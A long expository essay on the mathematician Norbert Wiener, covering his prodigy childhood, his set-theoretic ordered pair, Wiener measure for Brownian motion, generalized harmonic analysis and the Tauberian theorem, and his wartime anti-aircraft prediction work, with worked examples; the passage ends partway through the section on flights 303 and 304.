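# Norbert Wiener: his life, mathematics and founding of cybernetics

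## Childhood, education and early work in logic, 1894 to 1919

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 and founded cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Mathematicians remember him mainly for his earlier rigorous mathematical model of Brownian motion, the irregular movement of a small particle struck by molecules, and for his theory of how irregular signals such as noise divide into frequencies. During the Second World War he tried to predict the flight of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. Afterwards he refused military work and warned the public about automation. He first became famous as a child prodigy, earning a college degree at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate at eighteen, and he began his research career as a logician.

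### The memoirs and Leo Wiener's teaching

Most of what is known about Wiener's childhood comes from his own memoirs. *Ex-Prodigy* (1953) covers his youth, and *I Am a Mathematician* (1956) covers his later career. His father, Leo Wiener, dominates *Ex-Prodigy*. Leo was born in Białystok in the Russian Empire and reached the United States at eighteen with no money. He worked as a factory hand, farmer and peddler, and became professor of Slavic languages at Harvard without taking a university degree.

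When Norbert was seven, he did not fit into any grade at the local public school, so Leo took him out and taught him at home. They studied Latin, German and a standard series of mathematics textbooks up to analytic geometry. Lessons were friendly until the boy made his first mathematical mistake, when, in the memoir's phrase, the loving father turned into the "avenger of the blood". *Wiener's Life* (1966), by Norman Levinson, gives this account some outside support. Levinson, a mathematician who met Wiener in 1933, recalled that Wiener's eyes still filled with tears when he described reciting those lessons.

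Leo also told newspapers and magazines that his son had no unusual gifts, only better training. In The New York Review of Books, the physicist Freeman Dyson quotes Norbert's complaint that Leo, through this publicity, told the world that "my failures were my own but my successes were my father's". *Ex-Prodigy*, written some forty years later, reads in large part as a reply to Leo. Segal (1992), in *Norbert Wiener*, calls its portrait of him highly adulatory, with mostly emotional reservations. The IEEE Computer Society's *Norbert Wiener* quotes Wiener as saying that he became a scholar partly by his father's will and equally by his own "internal destiny".

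Levinson thought Wiener's memoirs entirely honest and "entirely subjective", too kind to some people and too harsh on others. Hans Freudenthal, in his encyclopedia entry *Wiener, Norbert*, found them frank and free of pose, but concluded that Wiener never had any idea how he looked to others. These judgments suggest that the memoirs are generally reliable on what Wiener felt, but that other evidence is needed on why people treated him as they did. The same caution applies to what he later wrote about his wartime engineering.

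### Four institutions and three degrees

Wiener entered Ayer High School in Massachusetts at nine and finished in 1906, aged eleven. Leo then sent him to Tufts College instead of Harvard, to spare the nervous boy the entrance examinations and press attention. He took his degree in mathematics in 1909 but was not yet strong in the subject. By his own account, his one advanced course, on the theory of equations, was too hard for him. He was more interested in physics, chemistry and home-made electrical experiments, and Levinson concluded that if he was a prodigy in anything, it was engineering.

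Norbert wanted to be a biologist, and in 1909 he entered Harvard's graduate school to study zoology. He failed at the laboratory work because he had poor eyesight, clumsy hands and little patience. Leo suggested philosophy, and in 1910 Norbert went to Cornell on a scholarship. The New York World's *Cornell's Young Marvel* reported on his sixteenth birthday but mistakenly called him Nicholas. The year went badly, and Cornell did not renew the scholarship. Norbert partly blamed the vegetarian diet his father had imposed on him. Levinson thought this far-fetched, and homesickness and immaturity seem enough to explain the bad year. Leo arranged a transfer back to Harvard in 1911. Norbert came to resent this as interference, although it led directly to his doctorate.

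Reference works disagree about Wiener's degrees. Some give him a Cornell master's degree, and some describe his doctorate as one in mathematics or mathematical logic. The best record is the Guggenheim Foundation's *Norbert Wiener*, which reprints an entry from its report for 1926–27, when he held one of its fellowships. It lists a Harvard A.M. in 1912 and a Harvard Ph.D. in 1913, but no degree for his year at Cornell in 1910–11. Segal and the Concise Encyclopedia of Tufts History both describe the doctorate as one in philosophy. The thesis was on mathematical logic, which probably explains the confusion about the field.

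### The thesis

In *A Comparison Between the Treatment of the Algebra of Relations*, Wiener (1913) compared the system of the German logician Ernst Schröder with that of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, who attempted to derive mathematics from logic in *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13). The Harvard philosopher Josiah Royce was ill, so Wiener worked under Karl Schmidt of Tufts, who suggested the topic.

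A relation, such as "is less than" or "is a parent of", holds between things taken in a definite order. Schröder treated a relation as a collection of ordered pairs. Among the numbers 1, 2 and 3, "is less than" is the collection (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3). Whitehead and Russell derived relations from propositional functions, expressions such as "x is less than y" that become true or false once someone fills in x and y. The disagreement was partly philosophical. As Kanamori explains in *The Empty Set, the Singleton, and the Ordered Pair* (2003), Russell had criticised Schröder's approach in 1903 because he thought a relation was something real beyond the list of things it connects.

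Wiener found the thesis easy to write. After studying with Russell he decided that he had "missed almost every issue of true philosophical significance".

### The ordered pair

He did better a few months later, with a short note that grew out of Russell's course at Cambridge. *Principia* treated relations separately from sets, which led to repeated proofs. For example, according to the blog The Universe of Discourse (2021), Whitehead and Russell define the union of two sets and prove that it is commutative and associative, then define the union of two relations in a separate section and prove the same theorems in the same way. If a relation were a set of ordered pairs, the theorems about sets would cover both cases.

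The difficulty was the pair. A set has no order, so {1, 2} and {2, 1} are the same set. The Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano had stated in 1897 the only property anyone needs from an ordered pair:

(x, y) = (a, b) exactly when x = a and y = b.

Peano added that he did not know how to build such a thing out of simpler notions. Wiener's note, presented to the Cambridge Philosophical Society on 23 February 1914, did it with sets alone:

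(x, y) = {{{x}, ∅}, {{y}}}

Here ∅ is the empty set. The two members of the outer set can always be told apart by their number of elements. The member {{x}, ∅} has two, because {x} is not empty and so differs from ∅, while {{y}} has one. Removing two layers of braces from the one-element member gives y. Discarding ∅ from the two-element member and then removing two layers of braces gives x. So (1, 2) and (2, 1) become different sets, {{{1}, ∅}, {{2}}} and {{{2}, ∅}, {{1}}}.

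Peano's property follows. If (x, y) and (a, b) are the same set, their two-element members must match, so x = a, and their one-element members must match, so y = b. The argument also holds when x and y are equal.

The simpler definition {{x, ∅}, {y}} needs a special case because, as The Universe of Discourse points out in another post, it shrinks to {{∅}} when x and y are both the empty set. The extra braces in Wiener's definition also satisfy Russell's theory of types in *Principia*, which sorts objects into levels and allows a set to contain only things from the level just below it. If x and y are on the same level, then {{x}, ∅} and {{y}} are both two levels higher and can belong to one set. Replacing {{y}} with {y} would put the two on different levels, so they could not belong to the same set.

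Once a pair is defined as a set, a relation is a set of sets, and logic no longer needs relations as a separate kind of object. *Principia* relied on an "axiom of reducibility", which guarantees that any propositional function has an equivalent of a certain simple form. It needed one version of the axiom for functions of one variable and another for functions of two. Wiener's definition of the pair made the two-variable version unnecessary.

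Felix Hausdorff published a rival definition in the same year, {{x, 1}, {y, 2}}, where 1 and 2 are just two distinct labels. Hausdorff dated his preface 15 March 1914, three weeks after Wiener's note, but books took longer to print than notes, and Kanamori thinks Hausdorff may well have had the idea first. In 1921 Kazimierz Kuratowski found the version that textbooks now use:

(x, y) = {{x}, {x, y}}

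This definition uses only x and y, without the empty set or labels. The item in both inner sets is x, and the other is y. Mathematicians have readily accepted its drawback, which is that the pair collapses to {{x}} when x = y, a special case that Wiener had avoided.

Russell was not impressed by Wiener's reduction. He took order to be a basic feature of the world, so for him a trick for encoding it in set notation did not explain it. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine instead held up the ordered pair as a model of philosophical analysis, in which one works out what a troublesome notion is used for and then replaces it with anything clear that serves the same purpose. Wiener claimed only "a certain modest permanent position in mathematical logic" for the note, which seems about right.

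### Russell, Hardy and Göttingen, 1913–14

Wiener arrived in Cambridge in the autumn of 1913 on a Harvard travelling fellowship. Even this move away from home began with a letter from his father, Leo, to Bertrand Russell. Masani (1990) reprints the letter in *Bertrand Russell and Wiener's Postdoctoral Years, 1914—1917* as support for Norbert's complaints about an overbearing father.

Letters from that year survive and help to check the memoir. According to BRACERS (2014), the catalogue of Russell's correspondence at McMaster University, Russell wrote to Ottoline Morrell on 29 September that he had read the thesis and thought its author "more infant than phenomenon". He read it carefully all the same and returned it with a list of criticisms, to which Wiener drafted a reply. On 18 October a discouraged Wiener wrote to his father that Russell seemed dissatisfied with his views, his philosophical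 ability and him personally. Wiener disliked Russell too, and about a week later, in a letter also in BRACERS, he described Russell's mind as a "keen, cold, narrow logical machine", though he allowed that Russell was a wonderfully accurate thinker within his limits.

By the new year things had improved. Russell wrote to Morrell on 27 January 1914 that he could not quite agree with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that if Wiener was good at mathematics, then mathematics must be no good. On 20 February Wiener reported "a very important discovery" that Russell wanted in print at once so that he could cite it in his forthcoming lectures in Boston. This was more likely Wiener's work on the theory of time than the ordered pair, which he presented three days later. On 6 March he wrote that Russell liked the work on time best of his recent work, and in his memoir he recalled no particular approval from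 Russell for the ordered pair. By early March Russell was writing to Harvard in Wiener's favour.

Russell probably helped Wiener most by telling him that a philosopher of mathematics ought to learn some mathematics. He also suggested Einstein's 1905 papers, including the one on Brownian motion. Wiener so attended lectures on the theory of real functions by G. H. Hardy, the leading English mathematician of the day. The lectures covered the Lebesgue integral, a way of defining areas and averages that works for very irregular functions. When Russell left for America, Wiener spent the rest of the academic year at Göttingen, where he heard David Hilbert and Edmund Landau on mathematics and Edmund Husserl on philosophy. He made friends there and first experienced obsessive research, but none of the three lecturers affected him as Russell and Hardy had.

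Segal holds that Hardy, more than Russell, made Wiener a mathematician, by encouraging him and showing him depth and polish in mathematics. Freudenthal says flatly that neither Hardy nor the Göttingen professors converted him to mathematics. The dates favour Freudenthal. Wiener kept publishing in logic and philosophy, and in 1916 he was still looking for a job in philosophy. By his own account, he began to understand modern mathematics properly only in about 1919, when he read books that had belonged to G. M. Green, his sister Constance's fiancé, who had died in the influenza epidemic. One of them was Lebesgue's book on integration, a subject Hardy had taught him five years before. Hardy's lectures eventually mattered a great deal, as did his later support, but I would not call what happened in 1913 a conversion.

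### Harvard and MIT

The war cut short a second fellowship year in England, and Wiener finished it at Columbia University. In 1915 he returned to Harvard for a year as an assistant in philosophy. He then taught mathematics at the University of Maine, where the students tormented him, and worked briefly for General Electric and for an encyclopedia. In 1918 the mathematician Oswald Veblen recruited him to the Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland to help compute the tables that gunners use to aim. He liked the company of other mathematicians there, and enlisted as a private while doing the same work. After the war, Veblen took several of the younger men to Princeton, but not Wiener.

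Wiener never got the post he wanted at Harvard. He blamed antisemitism at the university, particularly the hostility of the mathematician G. D. Birkhoff. Levinson gave other reasons. In 1915 a former fellow student told the philosophy department that Wiener had once bribed a janitor to find out his examination grades. Wiener had obtained the grades, but without a bribe, and the story must have hurt him. During his year as an assistant he gave a voluntary series of lectures on building mathematical objects out of logical ones, much as he had built the ordered pair. Birkhoff attended and found gaps in the reasoning. Levinson thought that successful lectures might have secured Wiener's future in philosophy. Wiener's recommendations were weak, and Levinson could not see how they could have been strong.

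None of this disproves the charge. Levinson thought that Leo's position at Harvard had been harder because he was an Eastern European Jewish immigrant, and Levinson's article appeared in a memorial issue of the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin*, where criticism of Harvard would be unlikely. Birkhoff could have been both prejudiced and right about the gaps. But Harvard had given Wiener two travelling fellowships, and the philosophy department kept its promise of an assistantship after hearing the janitor story. Prejudice may have counted against Wiener, but it is not needed to explain why he failed to get a post in 1916.

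W. F. Osgood, a Harvard mathematician, recommended Wiener to MIT in the spring of 1919, though Wiener never felt that he owed him anything. Levinson wondered whether Osgood would have recommended him if Leo had not been a friend and colleague, since Wiener had only an undergraduate degree in mathematics, a poor teaching record and no papers in what mathematicians then counted as their subject. MIT's mathematics department was not distinguished either, and existed mainly to teach calculus to engineers. Wiener started out teaching it for more than twenty hours a week. His colleagues did not look down on him and were willing to listen to his ideas.

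## Random motion and harmonic analysis at MIT, 1919 to 1940

Wiener's first important work at MIT was on Brownian motion, which physicists seemed to have settled. In 1905 and 1906 Albert Einstein and Marian von Smoluchowski explained how the molecules of a liquid produce it. Einstein showed that the average squared displacement of a particle grows in proportion to time, so a particle typically needs four times as long to drift twice as far. The French physicist Jean Perrin confirmed this by experiment.

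These results describe where a particle is likely to be at a given moment, or how a crowd of particles spreads. Wiener asked about the whole path of one particle, including how likely it is to stray beyond a certain distance at some time in the next minute, and whether it has a definite velocity at each instant.

### Averages over curves

Wiener took up Russell's suggestion of Brownian motion only after he had met the mathematical side of the subject separately. In 1919 he asked a young mathematician, I. A. Barnett, for a problem, and Barnett suggested a theory of probability in which the random outcome is a whole curve instead of a number. Segal regards the match between the two suggestions as a coincidence, since Barnett's problem had no special connection with Brownian motion. Genthon (2020) recounts in *The concept of velocity in the history of Brownian motion* that Wiener first tried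 his ideas on turbulence, found it too hard, and then turned to Brownian motion.

The right weights were hard to find. To average over points in a plane, one can weight each region by its area. A curve has a position at every instant, so averaging over curves requires something like volume in infinitely many dimensions, where ordinary volume does not work. In n dimensions, a cube with sides of length ½ has volume (½)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. If the sides have length 2, the volume grows without limit.

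In his papers of 1920 to 1922, Wiener used a theory that Percy Daniell had published in 1918, which did not depend on volume. It starts with the averages of very simple functions and extends them to more complicated functions by taking limits. Wiener's 1920 paper was purely abstract. In 1921 he applied the method to Brownian paths, and in 1922 he sorted the paths by "windows", ranges of position through which a path must pass at chosen times.

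His best-known paper on the subject, *Differential Space* (1923), used a different method, which came from France. René Gateaux, a young mathematician who died at the front in October 1914, left unfinished manuscripts on averages in infinitely many dimensions. Mazliak (2015), in *The Ghosts of the École Normale*, traces how the manuscripts reached Paul Lévy in 1919. Lévy approximated a curve by n values, treated these as the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional sphere, averaged over the sphere and let n grow. Wiener credited Lévy with explaining the method to him in person.

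Wiener switched coordinates from a Brownian particle's successive positions to its changes in position over n short, equal intervals, because these changes are independent of one another, unlike the positions. The name "differential space" refers to these differences. As n grows, the change over any fixed interval comes to follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that Einstein had found by physical reasoning.

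### Wiener measure

The result is Wiener measure, a rule that gives probabilities to whole sets of continuous random paths. In modern form, with x(t) for the position at time t, it rests on three conditions:

1. Every path is continuous and starts at 0, so x(0) = 0.
2. The change x(u) − x(t) between times t and u follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance u − t. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)
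3. Changes over separate intervals are independent.

These conditions fix the probability that a path passes through any finite set of windows. At time 1 the variance is 1, so the path lies between −1 and 1 with a probability of about 68%. For two windows, from a to b at time s and from c to d at a later time t, the probability is

P = ∫ₐᵇ ∫꜀ᵈ p(x, s) p(y − x, t − s) dy dx, where p(x, s) = e^(−x²/2s) / √(2πs).

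The first factor covers the change up to time s, and the second covers the change from s to t. Condition 3 justifies multiplying them.

For example, the probability that a path is above 0 at both time ½ and time 1 is 3/8. The changes in the two halves are independent and have the same variance, so a point with these changes as its coordinates is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The path is above 0 at both times for directions that span 135 of the 360 degrees. By symmetry, it is below 0 at both times with probability 3/8, which leaves 1/8 for each of the two cases in which it is above 0 at one time and below 0 at the other.

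Wiener then treated each entire path as a single point in a probability space, which Segal considers the main novelty. Wiener also had to show that when infinitely many sets of paths do not overlap, the probability of their union equals the sum of their separate probabilities. This let him go beyond finite lists of windows to questions that involve every instant at once, such as whether a path is continuous. Pitman and Yor (2018), in *A guide to Brownian motion and related stochastic processes*, credit Wiener's 1923 paper with the proof that there is a random process with these normal, independent changes and continuous paths.

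About 32% of paths reach 1 by time 1. That is twice the share that are above 1 at time 1, about 16%, because a path that reaches 1 earlier is equally likely to finish above or below it.

In 1930 Wiener gave a third construction, which turned the choice of a random path into the choice of a random number between 0 and 1. He divided the line from 0 to 1 into pieces whose lengths matched the probabilities of groups of paths. For the four groups in the example above, the lengths are 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8. (They are unequal because a particle above 0 at time ½ is more likely to be above 0 than below it at time 1, although Genthon gives each group 1/4.) He then divided each piece again, using more times and narrower windows, which gave 256 groups at the second stage. In the limit, a point on the line corresponds to a single path, and averages over paths become ordinary Lebesgue integrals over the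 numbers from 0 to 1.

### Paths without velocity

Perrin had remarked that the tracks of Brownian particles resemble curves without tangents, which mathematicians had invented and many people thought had nothing to do with nature. Wiener quoted the remark in 1923, and his measure made it possible to test the comparison for idealised Brownian paths.

Over a time h, the change in position along a Brownian path has variance h, so its typical size is √h. The average slope over that time is about √h / h = 1/√h, which is 10 for h = 0.01 and 100 for h = 0.0001. As h shrinks, these estimates of speed grow without limit, whereas those for a moving car settle down to a definite value.

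This calculation describes what typically happens at one chosen instant, but a path has infinitely many instants, and some could be exceptions. In 1923 Wiener partly resolved this by dividing the time from 0 to 1 into n equal steps and adding up the squares of the changes. On a smooth curve each change is roughly 1/n, so the squares add up to about n × 1/n² = 1/n, which goes to 0. On a Brownian path each change is roughly 1/√n, so the squares add up to about 1 however large n is. Wiener called the limit of this sum "a kind of coefficient of non-differentiability". The absolute values of the changes add up to about √n, so the path is infinitely long and its slope is unbounded.

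That still allowed a velocity at scattered instants. In a 1933 paper, Wiener, the English mathematician Raymond Paley and the Polish mathematician Antoni Zygmund proved that the probability of a path having a velocity at even one instant is 0.

A real particle does have a velocity, because it has mass and keeps some of its motion for roughly a hundred-millionth of a second before friction and new collisions wipe it out. Wiener knew that his model smoothed over the gaps between collisions, and he called it "an excellent surrogate for the cruder properties of the true Brownian motion". In a second, little-read paper of 1921, he had assumed that the velocity exists, accounted for both the collisions and the drag of the liquid, and concluded that Einstein's formula was accurate to about one part in a hundred million.

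Genthon found that Wiener had dropped a factor of 1/t from that estimate, where t is the length of the observation. With the factor restored, Perrin's measurements give an error of at most about 6 parts in 100 million after one second, but 6% after a millionth of a second. The slip didn't affect anything Perrin could have seen through a microscope, but it means that the estimate doesn't support using the model at arbitrarily short times. In 1930 the Dutch physicists Leonard Ornstein and George Uhlenbeck published a theory that includes the particle's velocity. Genthon describes the two theories as developing in parallel, with little communication between physicists and mathematicians.

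### Finding rhythms in noise

From the mid-1920s Wiener worked mainly on harmonic analysis, which breaks a function down into pure oscillations. The standard tools were Fourier series, for functions that repeat exactly, and Fourier integrals, for functions that die away. Neither suits white light or electrical noise, which go on indefinitely without repeating. The Danish mathematician Harald Bohr had recently developed a theory of functions that almost repeat, and Wiener used his Guggenheim fellowship of 1926–27 to work in Göttingen and with Bohr in Copenhagen. He published his own, more general theory in 1930 as *Generalized Harmonic Analysis*.

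The theory's main tool is autocorrelation, the average product of a time series with a copy of itself shifted by a fixed delay. (A time series is a quantity recorded over time.) For a time series f(t) and a delay τ it is

φ(τ) = lim (T→∞) (1/2T) ∫₋ᵀᵀ f(t) f(t + τ) dt.

At zero delay this is the average of f², which engineers call the power. The spectrum S(ω) describes how that power divides among frequencies, and the two are related by

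φ(τ) = ∫₀^∞ S(ω) cos(ωτ) dω.

One can also recover the spectrum from the autocorrelation. A pure tone has all its power at a single frequency, where S would have to be infinite. Wiener therefore worked with the total power up to each frequency, which jumps by a finite amount at a tone.

Take f(t) = cos(ωt). The product inside the average is

cos(ωt) cos(ωt + ωτ) = ½cos(ωτ) + ½cos(2ωt + ωτ).

The second term swings equally above and below zero as t varies, so it averages to zero over a long time. The autocorrelation is therefore ½cos(ωτ), which has the same frequency as the original and does not shrink in amplitude as the delay τ grows.

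The autocorrelation of noise falls towards 0 as the delay grows, because the noise's value now usually has little connection with its value much later. Suppose a tone with power ½ is mixed with unrelated noise with power 10. At zero delay the autocorrelation is 10.5, of which the tone contributes only 0.5. At long delays the noise contributes almost nothing, and the autocorrelation swings between about −½ and ½ at the tone's frequency. The method needs a long recording, because the noise does not average out over a short one. It also discards timing, so cos(ωt) and sin(ωt) have the same autocorrelation.

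In 1934 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin proved a corresponding result for random processes. Wiener had averaged one time series over all time, whereas Khinchin averaged over all the series that a random process might produce, assuming that the process's statistics do not change with time. Textbooks usually combine the two results as the Wiener–Khinchin theorem.

Wiener's memoir also connected harmonic analysis to his earlier work. He wanted to know how a resonator responds to completely irregular impulses, and he used Brownian motion as the simplest model of irregularity. The impulses would then be the velocity of a Brownian path, but a Brownian path has no velocity. One can avoid this problem by dividing time into short steps, multiplying the change in position over each step by the value of a chosen function f, and adding the results. As the steps shrink, the sum converges to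 a random quantity whose average square is ∫ f(t)² dt. If f(t) is cos(ωt) over a long time T, this average is about T/2 whatever the frequency. The impulses therefore have equal power at every frequency, and engineers call such a signal white noise.

In *The Homogeneous Chaos* (1938), Wiener moved beyond these weighted sums to nearly any quantity that depends on a Brownian path, and showed how to split such a quantity into uncorrelated parts of increasing complexity. Segal considers it the only one of Wiener's later mathematical works to match the depth of his earlier ones.

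### The Tauberian theorem

Mathematicians often know only a smoothed version of a quantity and want to draw conclusions about the quantity itself. Theorems that allow this under some extra condition are called Tauberian, after the Austrian mathematician Alfred Tauber. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had proved many of them by separate and difficult arguments. Wiener's *Tauberian Theorems* (1932) derived them from a single principle.

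A 24-hour moving average of temperature removes a perfectly regular daily cycle because the averaging weight's Fourier transform is zero at one cycle per day. Wiener proved that such zeros are the only obstacle to inferring the limit of one average from another. If a weight's Fourier transform is never zero, and a bounded quantity averaged with that weight settles to a limit, then its average with any other integrable weight settles to the corresponding limit too.

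This rests on a theorem about approximation. A function is integrable if the total area between its graph and the axis is finite. Sums of multiples of an integrable function's shifted copies can approximate every integrable function if and only if its Fourier transform is never zero. One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the transform is zero at some frequency, the transforms of all the shifted copies and their sums are also zero there, so no sum can come close to a function that contains that frequency. The hard half is proving that a transform with no zeros is enough. Wiener conjectured that a similar rule held for other classes of functions, but Segal later proved him wrong for some of them. Segal and others also found much shorter algebraic proofs of the original theorem.

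Wiener's student Shikao Ikehara adapted the method to prove the prime number theorem, that the ratio of the number of primes below n to n/log n approaches 1 as n grows. When n is a million, n/log n is about 72,400, and the true count is 78,498. Other mathematicians had proved the theorem in 1896, but Ikehara's proof is one of the simplest. The main fact it needs about the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the primes, is that the function is never zero at points with real part 1.

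### Recognition

This work made Wiener's name among mathematicians, with help from Hardy. According to Segal, his earlier theory of Brownian motion lay outside the mainstream of the 1920s, and the few who appreciated it, such as Lévy in France and Harald Cramér in Sweden, were not Americans. Wiener was somewhat better known then for potential theory, where he found a general way to solve problems such as finding the steady temperature inside a body from the temperature on its surface. In 1933 *Tauberian Theorems* won him the American Mathematical Society's Bôcher Prize, which he shared with Marston Morse, and the National Academy of Sciences elected him the same year.

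Levinson wrote that throughout his career Wiener gravely doubted whether his colleagues, especially in the United States, valued his work. Levinson called these doubts unwarranted, which seems fair for the years after 1933. In the 1920s, though, hardly any American mathematicians had taken up what is now Wiener's most admired work, and Segal notes that he never received many of the offers from leading universities that this work deserved.

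Opinion later shifted towards the Brownian work. The Times obituary linked all Wiener's outstanding contributions to analysis with the Fourier integral, which leaves out *Differential Space* and his work on potential theory. In 1992 Segal put the work on Brownian motion first and saw it as a forerunner of the general theory of probability that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933.

### Circuits

MIT's electrical engineers had more immediate uses for harmonic analysis. Many of them solved circuit problems with rules devised by the English engineer Oliver Heaviside, who treated differentiation as if it were an ordinary number. The rules usually worked, but nobody knew exactly when they were valid. In 1926 Wiener used Fourier methods to give them a more rigorous basis, and he wrote an appendix for a 1929 textbook on the subject by his colleague Vannevar Bush. He was also interested in Bush's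 differential analyzer, a large mechanical device for solving differential equations. Segal credits these contacts, and the contacts with Bell Telephone Laboratories that came through them, with keeping Wiener interested in applications.

His closest collaborator among the engineers was Yuk Wing Lee, who was born in Macau and completed his doctorate under Wiener in 1930. Lee wanted to design circuits that would produce a response an engineer specified. Wiener suggested writing the response as a sum of standard curves called Laguerre functions. Each function can be produced by its own simple circuit, and adding the circuits' outputs in the right proportions gives the desired response.

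Lee's circuit did not work at first. As his colleagues later told the story, Wiener thought for a moment and sent him to a paper by the English mathematician E. C. Titchmarsh. Lee had been choosing two parts of the circuit's response separately, roughly the part in step with the input and the part a quarter-cycle out of step. But a circuit cannot respond before a signal arrives, so the first part determines the second. Lee's examiners had never seen this relation and did not believe it until Wiener vouched for it. Lee and Wiener patented their circuits between 1935 and 1938 and sold the rights to AT&T.

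Wiener's other joint work of the 1930s also used the restriction that an effect cannot come before its cause. He and Paley, who died in an accident in 1933, worked out how the Fourier transform of a function behaves when the function is zero before a certain time, and so which frequency responses a real circuit can have. He and the German mathematician Eberhard Hopf solved a type of equation, now called the Wiener–Hopf equation, in which the unknown function covers only one side of zero, as when a device has access to a signal's past but not its future. In 1940 Wiener began to apply this equation and autocorrelation to the flight of aircraft.

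## Predicting aircraft and defining purpose, 1940 to 1943

In the early 1940s a shell from a heavy anti-aircraft gun took about 20 seconds to reach a high-flying bomber. A plane flying at 200 miles an hour covers more than a mile in that time, so the gunners had to aim well ahead of it. They relied on a predictor, a device that estimated where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Existing predictors assumed the plane would keep flying straight.

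Wiener came to the problem through servomechanisms, machines that use feedback to bring their output to a desired value, such as a motor that turns a gun to a chosen angle. In late 1940 he proposed designing them with the methods communication engineers used for circuits, and he soon turned to prediction. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a US body that funded wartime weapons research, began paying for the work that December. Wiener hired the engineer Julian Bigelow to help him.

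### Why the first circuit overshot

The simplest way to predict a plane's position is to measure its velocity, multiply it by the shell's flight time and add the result to the present position. This method magnifies small errors in the recorded position. If the recorded position wobbles by 1 yard either way every 6.3 seconds, the measured velocity will be off by as much as 1 yard per second, which adds an error of as much as 20 yards to a prediction 20 seconds ahead. If the wobble is twice as fast, the added error can reach 40 yards.

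Wiener first tried to design a circuit that would shift any signal forward by a fixed time. No stable circuit can do this exactly, so he tested approximations on Bush's differential analyzer, using paths made of straight segments. Wiener (1942) reported in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* that a circuit that predicted well along a straight segment overshot enormously at the next corner. The circuit magnified the high frequencies in an abrupt turn, just as the velocity method magnifies a fast wobble. Adding stages made the overshoot grow exponentially, while removing them made the prediction crude.

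Any design therefore had to trade accuracy on smooth stretches against stability at corners. The best compromise depended on how often planes turned and how badly gunners tracked them, so Wiener and Bigelow took a statistical approach.

### Choosing the weights

They first needed a measure of error. Wiener chose the mean square error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual values. He preferred it to the obvious measure, the number of hits, because hits come in whole numbers and the calculus he wanted to use needs a quantity that varies smoothly.

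Wiener knew that judging predictions by their squared error had serious faults. He thought a miss by 100 yards wasted a shell as completely as a miss by a mile, yet squaring counts the mile about 310 times as heavily. Squaring also rewards cutting an error from 20 yards to 15, although he assumed that any burst within 40 yards would destroy the plane. The NDRC's editors added a footnote calling the first point too strong, because a shell could sometimes do vital damage from more than 400 feet away.

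Let x(t) be a time series recorded once a second and measured from its average. The method predicts its value α seconds ahead as a weighted sum of the present value and N past ones:

prediction = w(0)x(t) + w(1)x(t − 1) + … + w(N)x(t − N).

With the best weights, the error has an average product of zero with every value in the sum. If its average product with x(t − j) were positive, a slightly larger w(j) would reduce the mean square error, and if it were negative, a slightly smaller one would. Setting all these average products to zero gives

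Σ w(k)φ(j − k) = φ(j + α), for j = 0, 1, …, N,

where the sum runs over k from 0 to N and φ is again the autocorrelation, the average product at a given delay. There is one equation for each unknown weight. If time is continuous and the past is unlimited, the sum becomes an integral and the result is a Wiener–Hopf equation.

With only the present value to go on, there is one equation, w(0)φ(0) = φ(α). If φ(0) = 1 and φ(α) = 0.6, the weight is 0.6. The variance of the error is then

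1 − 2(0.6)(0.6) + (0.6)² = 0.64.

Predicting no change would give 0.8, and always predicting the average would give 1. The best prediction lies between the current value and the average, because an unusually high value will probably be followed by a lower one.

A second value lets the method use the trend. Suppose the task is to predict one second ahead, with φ(0) = 1, φ(1) = 0.6 and φ(2) = 0.2. The equations are

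w(0) + 0.6w(1) = 0.6
0.6w(0) + w(1) = 0.2,

which give w(0) = 0.75 and w(1) = −0.25. Because the older value has a negative weight, the prediction is higher if the series has been rising than if it has been falling. The error variance drops from 0.64 to 0.60.

The same reasoning applies to removing noise from a signal. If the signal has variance 4 and unrelated noise has variance 1, the best estimate of the signal from one reading is 4/5 of that reading. This leaves an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the raw reading. Engineers call the general version, which uses many readings, the Wiener filter.

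Wiener set out the theory in a restricted NDRC report of February 1942, *The Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*. A series is stationary if its statistics do not change with time. Mindell reports in *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996) that engineers nicknamed the report the "Yellow Peril" for its yellow cover and difficult mathematics. Wiener considered it an empirical question whether real flights were similar enough for the method to work.

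### The spots of light

Before he and Wiener had any data on real flights, Bigelow built an apparatus to imitate them. Clockwork moved a spot of light across the wall of a room, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. Bigelow made the task too hard to do accurately by having the control set the second spot's velocity instead of its position and by giving the control a misleading feel. One recorder plotted the distance between the spots, and another plotted the same signal after it had passed through a prediction circuit, which Wiener and Bigelow had adjusted using the autocorrelation of earlier runs.

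On 1 July 1942 they demonstrated their predictor to a group from the NDRC that included Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran its work on gun control, and George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Stibitz operated it and recalled "the feeling of having my mind read". Weaver wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

His doubt was reasonable because the operator repeated one task on one machine, so earlier runs were a good guide to later ones, whereas a bomber pilot might do something new. The predictions also did not reach far enough ahead. In *The Ontology of the Enemy, an Interview with Peter Galison*, the historian tells Najafi that Wiener never got the predictor to work more than a couple of seconds in advance.

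The NDRC wanted evidence about real planes. Wiener and Bigelow toured military bases and laboratories with so little planning that Weaver proposed filing the matter under "innocents abroad". They brought back records of two flights, numbered 303 and 304, from the Antiaircraft Artillery Board at Camp Davis, North Carolina. Mindell dates the light-spot experiment after this tour, but Wiener's report, written within months, places it before.

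### Flights 303 and 304

Wiener compared his method with the memory-point method, which extends the straight line from a remembered past position through the present one. If a plane was at 900 yards ten seconds ago and is at 1,000 now, the method puts it at 1,200 in another twenty seconds. Wiener associated the method with Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories, although the NDRC's editors pointed out that Duncan Stewart, an engineer on their committee, had developed it much earlier.

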